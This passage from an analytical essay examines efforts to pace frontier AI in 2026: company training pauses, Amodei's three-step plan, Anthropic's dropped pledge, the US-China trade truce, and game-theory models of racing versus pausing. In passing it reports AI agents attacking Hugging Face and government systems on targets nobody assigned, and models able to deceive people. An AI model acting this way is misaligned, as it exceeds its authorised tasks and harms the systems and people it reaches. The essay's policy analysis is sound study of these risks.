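Other companies kept releasing models. xAI launched Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence*, 2026). During the September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first for a restricted group of users (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

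These launches are weak evidence that rivals took advantage of OpenAI. Opus 5.5 appeared three days before OpenAI announced the pause, and developers usually finish training a model some time before they release it. Training during the pause would be better evidence, but the companies don't publish what they train from week to week. If Anthropic or Google had slowed down in late September, OpenAI would have had no reliable way to know.

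OpenAI lost its share of first place on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. On 7 September, its model Astra was tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points, but by the end of the month Opus 5.5 led with 58. An 11-day pause that began two days before Opus 5.5 launched can't explain this change, though OpenAI might have responded sooner if it had released GPT-6.1.

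The evidence on revenue is similar. OpenAI's sales jumped after the first pause and later stalled after the release of GPT-6.2. Nobody has shown that the pauses drove customers away.

The two main halts at OpenAI lasted 25 days in total, about an eighth of the six to seven months by which ChinaTalk estimated that American developers led Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level, so 25 days could determine which of them is ahead. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave.

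### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In July employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help build a way to slow frontier development if that became necessary. Nolan counted more than 1,100 signatories at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The think tank IFP later counted more than 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours.

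The letter's signatories argued that AI companies were close to fully automating their own research and that this would be dangerous. They wanted governments to be able to slow this automation through international coordination, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses, but the accidents are a simpler explanation, at least for the timing.

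Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which says companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together to attack targets nobody had assigned them. The attack did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

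He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so there is more to study. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could, he believes, greatly reduce the danger. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. His plan has three steps:

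1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would need to help because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
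3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verification.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it and said he agreed that frontier development needed to be paced. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

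Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to hold back one of its own models. He holds that companies can slow down individually when they find a problem, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done in August. Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's proposal.

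### What the companies have carried out

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an excellent commitment but says the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Such access is risky and awkward for the companies because they have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who sees only part of a company's training can confirm that the visible part is safe but cannot tell how fast the company is advancing.

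On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed its support for steps like embedded evaluators. However, outside auditors can check a company's controls without slowing its training.

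Nobody has carried out the second step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) instead outlines an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

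Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable, industry-wide slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about OpenAI's pause. She argued that pacing means taking as long as necessary to reach a reasonable standard of safety.

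By Toner's definition, a pause should end when the company has fixed the problem. But accident costs can't sustain such a pause for long, because each repair lowers the expected cost of restarting. OpenAI's two halts followed this pattern. How long each lasted depended on how long engineers needed to secure the training environments, and would have even if OpenAI had no competitors.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

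Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Under the revised policy, it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe, and that the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. In terms of the trust dilemma, Anthropic thought restraint was worthwhile only if others joined in. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, although many people had taken the pledge as binding.

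The new version replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic said missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, but also called them "no hard commitments".

The August pause is consistent with this change. Closing some training environments for a few weeks did little to weaken Anthropic's position, whereas the old pledge could have required it to stop for as long as the danger lasted. Amodei's second step also fits, since coordinated limits would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. But in November he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This is close to the promise the company withdrew, but the new version has no stated test for when it would apply. Thezvi objects that Amodei has not explained how he would find out he was wrong.

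### The pauses and promises as signals

Most of what the companies did in 2026 was easy to reverse, whichever of Quek's four kinds of cost it involved.

| Action | Kind of cost | How the company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | Instalment, as each day delays the next model | Restart training |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Instalment, in lost sales | Release it or a successor |
| Monitoring during training | Instalment, in computing | Reduce the monitoring |
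| Rebuilding training and test environments | Sunk | Resume at full speed in the new ones |
| Public promises, including the White House accord | Tied hands, weakly | Break the promise and accept criticism |
| Embedded evaluators | Instalment, and tied hands | Restrict or end their access |

Even a company determined to win no matter what would have paused after the Hugging Face attack, because it can't build a product with agents that attack its own systems, and it needs to keep its staff. OpenAI had already lost several people who worked on safety, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. The pauses are good evidence that accidents hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, but weak evidence that either company would hold back when racing looked safe.

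Embedded evaluators are a better signal. Because they can report what they find, a company that intends to break its safety promises has more to fear from them than a company that intends to keep its word. They also make other promises more credible, because someone is more likely to notice a breach. How much better a signal they are depends on the access the companies are withholding.

Anthropic's dropped pledge shows how weakly a public promise can constrain a company. Some people criticised the change, but Anthropic's record stock-market listing went ahead within the year.

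### Commercial motives

A company could also benefit commercially from calling for a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers saw Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value, but notes that progress at the frontier had come to depend on Anthropic and OpenAI, and that other companies would struggle to catch them. Limiting the rate of progress could help those two keep their positions.

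Amodei openly says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He would also keep advanced chips from China and make it harder to copy American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese developers would therefore face the same restrictions as before, while the leading American developers agreed to slow down.

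A company about to sell shares might have a financial motive to appear responsible, but it also has to persuade buyers that it will grow quickly. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes this as an unresolved tension. Many of the employees who signed the July letter probably own shares in their companies, and a slowdown could lower the value of those shares.

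Amodei's proposals for legislation also count against the idea that he wants protection from regulators. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says federal rules should generally leave states free to adopt stricter ones, and that complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. Thezvi supports both positions but criticizes Anthropic's strategy, because trying to lead the industry on safety still means racing towards more powerful AI and encourages others to race too.

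Leaders have a reason to keep an agreement that suits them, but everyone behind them has a reason to refuse it, as Germany refused Churchill's naval holiday. Meta fits this pattern, but Musk and Hassabis do not. Both supported Amodei even though Alberto considered their companies unlikely to catch up, but neither has agreed to a limit on training.

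## The United States and China: a trade truce and no agreed AI slowdown

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments both rejected Dario Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI. The same month, they extended a truce in a trade war that had been hurting both countries. The trade war did harm mainly through retaliation, because each government could cut off goods that the other's industries needed. In AI, the governments are most likely to be deterred by the risk of an accident, and how much that risk deters each one depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is.

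### The trade war of 2025

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics. The United States and its allies control most of the technology for making advanced AI chips. In December 2024 the Biden government widened its limits on chip exports. China responded by banning sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recounts the next steps. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and China put export controls on seven rare earths. Tariffs between the two countries rose above 100%. That spring the United States also blocked sales to China of some Nvidia chips and chip-design software, then allowed them over the summer as the two sides negotiated.

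In late September the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China widened its rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened another 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and both governments drew back.

China suspended the October controls for a year, along with measures against American shipping, according to Shorouk News' Arabic article *الصين وأمريكا تتفقان على تمديد الهدنة التجارية لمدة عام*. Trump halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl, leaving a total tariff of 47% on Chinese goods. The United States suspended its rule on half-owned companies, and in November China suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. But China kept the licensing system it set up in April, and the United States kept its older limits on advanced chips.

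Escalation hurt the two countries in different ways. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and 80% of its natural graphite, so American manufacturers could not find other suppliers at short notice. Lacking a magnet worth a few dollars can delay production of a whole car, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it had run out of them. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down. China mainly lost export sales and access to chips. Americans also bore some of the cost of the tariffs, since importers pay them.

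### How the truce has fared

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. In September, as Xi arrived in Washington for a summit, the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The leaders also agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods.

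In November, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of AI chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated the understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November, five days after the meeting, the ministry kept the minerals ban on hold until 27 January. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

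Both governments have held back their most damaging measures while adding smaller ones. From 29 December, Chinese exporters will need a licence to sell certain walking and wheeled robots abroad, according to the German article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*. American officials complain that China has not eased the supply of rare earths as it promised. *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, another German article, reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets in the first eight months of 2026, but only 9.6%, about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States. The small American share could mean that China is slow to grant licences or that American buyers are finding other suppliers.

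Some analysts think delay suits Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, says in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* that the Chinese leadership's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". But the United States is also using the time. From January 2027, its defence contractors are barred from buying magnets made in China. The truce gives both countries time to reduce the harm they would suffer from further escalation. Once American industry can manage without Chinese minerals, or Chinese industry without American chips, the other side's threat to withhold them loses its force.

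### What the two governments agreed about AI

The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. At the Washington summit in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

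Bessent said in a speech before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries would use the dialogue to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). After Shenzhen he said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI without giving details.

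None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, and has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" it. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. A few American politicians want to go much further than these agreements, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

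The incident channel could still keep an accident from escalating. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and got into government systems in Australia. If American agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But the channel also weakens one reason to pause the race, because it makes accidents less likely to cause a war.

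In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials who support the talks argue for a different benefit, which is that Washington would gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing reason to say little.

### Why trade and AI turned out differently

The trade war meets most of the six conditions for cost to sustain a pause, and the AI race meets few of them.

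| Condition | Trade war | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls on those who decide | Largely, through idle factories and angry farmers | Weakly, since companies and their victims have borne most accident costs |
| Cost weighs about equally | Roughly, since each controls something the other needs | Unclear, since it depends on each government's beliefs |
| Cost rises with each step | Up to a point | Probably, but so may the benefits |
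| Stopping together removes the cost | Mostly, once trade resumes | Only in part, since people already use risky models |
| Cheating shows before it pays | Usually | Not reliably |
| No cheap way round | For some years | No, because of better methods and distillation |

The trade war is weakest on the third condition. Many goods no longer sell at a tariff above 100%, so doubling the tariff does little further damage. The two governments kept up the pressure by moving to other goods, such as magnets and software.

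The fifth condition separates the cases more clearly. An importer knows when a shipment of gallium hasn't arrived, and a government has to publish a tariff for customs officers to collect it. Slow licensing is harder to prove, which may be why the two sides still argue about rare earths. Even an undetected violation cannot win a trade war for good. If China delayed magnet exports for a year, the United States could still retaliate afterwards.

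Another, simpler explanation is that suspending a tariff or an export ban ends a measure that was hurting a government's own economy, whereas slowing AI means giving up revenue, military uses and perhaps a cure for some disease. If both governments judged the risk of an AI catastrophe to be small, they would refuse to slow down even with all six conditions met, because they would see little harm to avoid.

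### How bad must a catastrophe look?

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on the assumption that superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive military advantage. If the gains came gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects, which would weaken both the case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's case against it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a government must think losing control of superintelligence would be before it prefers to pause. In the paper's model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The first to build a superintelligence it can control gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a state races and finishes first, it has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case both states lose C. A state that pauses and still finishes first keeps control.

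Two more quantities determine who is likely to win. The capability gap is the leader's head start, and technological uncertainty, written σ, sets how far that head start decides the result. There are four possible outcomes:

- *Safe harmony*: both states pause.
- *Preemption*: both states race.
- *Trust*: each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the other state races to overtake it.

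A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the chance that a winner who raced keeps control (0.85), and P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For two evenly matched rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. A government should therefore pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning would be good.

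Racing against a state that pauses raises a government's chance of finishing first from 50% to 82%. Some of those wins end in catastrophe, so its chance of a safe win is 69.5%, a gain of 19.5 points. The chance of catastrophe is 12.3%. The gain and the loss balance when catastrophe is 19.5/12.3, or 1.59, times as bad as a win is good.

If the rival races, the threshold is much higher. The next table gives both thresholds for evenly matched rivals and for a leader with an 88% chance of winning (a gap of 0.2 in the model).

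| A state should pause if C is at least | Level rivals | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rival pauses | 1.59 | 0 | 3.56 |
| When the rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

If both governments put C at 3, evenly matched rivals face a trust dilemma, but when one has the larger lead, it pauses and the follower races. If both put C at 5, evenly matched rivals still need to trust each other, but a government with the larger lead pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. A large lead can therefore prevent a joint pause or make one easier, depending on how high the follower puts C.

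Greater uncertainty (σ) and a smaller prize (W) both favour restraint. With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, the first threshold for level rivals is 1.59. It falls to 0.76 if σ rises to 0.2, or to 0.81 if W instead falls to 0.7.

The cost in this model is how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be. Spending isn't in the formula, so making a data centre ten times more expensive wouldn't change either government's choice. As evidence that the perceived cost is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite polls, open letters by researchers and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These show growing concern, but they don't show that Trump or Xi thinks a catastrophe would be 1.59 times as bad as victory would be good. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he doesn't. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute,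 which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe.

The model also makes a pause unusually attractive, because when both states pause, one of them still safely builds superintelligence and wins. A real moratorium would postpone the prize, perhaps indefinitely, so the thresholds apply to it only if a government values the present situation about as much as an even chance of winning. The assumption that a pausing state can still win also explains why a large enough C can justify pausing alone. If two states are evenly matched and only one pauses, it still has an 18% chance of finishing first. In the simpler game earlier, a state that held back alone had no such chance of preventing the shared damage, and restraint was never the better choice against a rival certain to race.

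### Repeated play and a final winner

Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, but governments can watch each other and respond. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cheats loses its rival's future cooperation.

Suppose each side gets a benefit of 6 a year when both show restraint and 2 a year when both race. A side that cheats gets 10 that year, but its rival then finds out and both race forever. Each side values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit this year. Permanent restraint is then worth 6/(1 − 0.9), or 60. Cheating is worth 10 now plus 18 from the later years of racing, or 28 in total, so neither side cheats.

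Now let cheating have a chance q of winning the race for good, which would pay 10 in every later year. The value of cheating becomes

10 + 9 × [10q + 2(1 − q)] = 28 + 72q

That exceeds 60 once q is above 32/72, so restraint holds only while a side that cheats once has less than about a 44% chance of winning permanently.

The United States and China can keep a trade truce partly because neither can win so completely that the other's next tariff stops mattering. An AI pause would be much harder to sustain between states that expect superintelligence to settle the contest, because punishment only works on a rival that is still vulnerable to it. The trade truce is therefore a weak precedent for anyone who expects an AI victory to be final.

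One reply, which depends on early detection, is that a single year's cheating is unlikely to be enough, because a secret project might need several years and thousands of chips, and the other side could restart its own research as soon as it noticed. If a cheater could race for three years before its rival found out, and its chance of a permanent win were the same each year, restraint would hold only if that annual chance were below about 12%. The threshold would be even lower if the cheating went undetected for longer.

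Another reply is that victory may not be so attractive. Suppose a permanent win carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that leaves the winner losing 20 in every later year. The average value of winning then falls from 10 a year to 5.5 (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20), which is less than the 6 from restraint, so in this example cheating is the worse choice even if it is certain to win. Fear of an accident deters cheating here when later punishment cannot, but only for a government that believes in the danger. A government that put the risk at 1% would expect an average of 9.7 a year and could still be tempted to cheat.

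The prize may also be less final than the example assumes. The losing country could still retaliate if it had a strong nuclear deterrent or could copy the winner's model within months. The 10 a year would then not last, and repeated play would do more to sustain a pause.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state could also punish its rival before the race ends. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Because every state would expect this response, none would make such a bid.

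Sabotage by a rival mainly harms the state that races, which makes it a better deterrent than an accident that harms everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, restraint became the better choice, whatever the rival did, once the penalty for racing exceeded 4. If a government thought sabotage had a 50% chance of happening, the damage would have to exceed 8 to have the same effect.

Critics doubt that a rival could judge when to act. A rival that attacked early might destroy an ordinary commercial data centre, but if it waited, the developer might already have copied the finished model elsewhere. As training methods improve, a dangerous project could also need fewer chips and be easier to hide. Nuclear deterrence is easier because each side can usually tell when missiles are in the air and only has to threaten retaliation afterwards.

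The threat could start a war, which is why Katzke and Futerman counted such attacks among the dangers of racing. They think a race would avoid this danger only if rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or believed they could still win. China may believe today that it can still win. A government six or seven months behind has more reason to keep building than to bomb the leader, but that could change if it fell much further behind.

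Threats of sabotage also make verification harder. A state that fears an attack will hide or bury its data centres, even if it intends to keep an agreement.

### What each side could detect

Satellites can detect a large data centre while it is still under construction. They can also show power lines and cooling equipment, as they did at Microsoft's delayed site in Texas. A ban on new data centres above a certain size would therefore be fairly easy to check, and violations would usually be visible a year or more before the site was ready.

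Limits on existing data centres are much harder to verify. From above, a building used to train a new model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be separate from civilian AI and the wider economy, and verification has worked under those conditions before. That might be true of a secret government programme, but American companies now train their best models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. To check a limit on training, inspectors would need access to the sites or to records of how the chips had been used.

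An inspector with such access can confirm that a company has paused, but may also learn how its methods work and where its data centres are vulnerable. Chips in third countries make a pause harder to verify. The White House has claimed, for example, that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand. Satellite images also cannot reveal a new training method.

### Whether the United States could slow down alone

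Two recent proposals concern how far the United States could slow down without China's cooperation, which avoids the problem of trust. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) assumes the safety case for pacing holds and considers only national security. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. He considers this a more durable advantage than a research lead of a few months. He would cap the compute that companies use for research but let them keep deploying AI.

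More compute speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could use part of its lead for safety work and security, then match the Chinese pace with a fraction of its own chips.

Suppose China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and China puts half a unit into research. If the United States matched that with a single research programme, it would have 8.5 units left to run AI workers, 17 times China's remaining half-unit. If three American companies each matched the Chinese effort, the United States would have 7.5 units left, still 15 times as much as China.

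Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might cause no overall delay, because accidents have forced OpenAI to stop training and cancel a release. That seems too optimistic unless the slowdown is mild. OpenAI's two main halts lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. A company that ran its research 20% slower to avoid them would lose more time than it saved, unless it also avoided a much worse accident.

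His stronger argument is that slower development would give American companies time to improve their security. They are not on course to protect their models against a determined state, and a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the United States limits companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk expects the first to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it. It says the second would probably preserve the lead, because later releases would also delay Chinese copying. It concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

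The first scenario is easier to judge with numbers. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12- to 15-fold a year, the rate implied by the earlier estimates, a company that gives up half its compute falls back by about three months. Giving up three-quarters sets it back six or seven months, which is China's entire estimated lag. These are one-off losses if the remaining compute keeps growing as fast as before. A cap that stopped this growth would set the company back further each year.

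Estimates of the American compute advantage differ, however. ChinaTalk relies on a figure of 16 to 1 for the leading companies, while Parrack gives 3.5 to 1 for one company and its Chinese counterpart. They may be counting different companies or different chips. The 16 to 1 figure implies that Chinese developers have halved the American lead by following closely. At 3.5 to 1, compute alone should give the Americans a lead of only about six months, which is roughly their actual lead. Chinese developers would then have gained little from American models and would keep most of their speed if the Americans slowed down.

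Parrack raises three objections to his own case. China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. If five companies held equal shares of the American total, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as all of China. Export controls might also fail. Finally, the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind. This risk grows with the length of the slowdown, because American officials can see the models that Chinese companies release but not always the ones they are training.

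Neither proposal would give China much reason to slow down too. China would see a rival that had slowed its research but still had nine times as much compute and could speed up again whenever it chose. Germany made a similar complaint about Churchill's proposed naval holiday, which would have preserved Britain's lead. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for the outcome in which a leader pauses while its rival races. In their model, this outcome is stable only as long as the leader expects to stay ahead.

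The American lead also depends on export controls, which China is using the trade truce to resist. The United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China while closing off China's access to chips through overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the restrictions as a spiral that Beijing badly wants to stop. If Washington slowed its own AI companies, it would need the export controls more, and China could respond by cutting off the minerals again.
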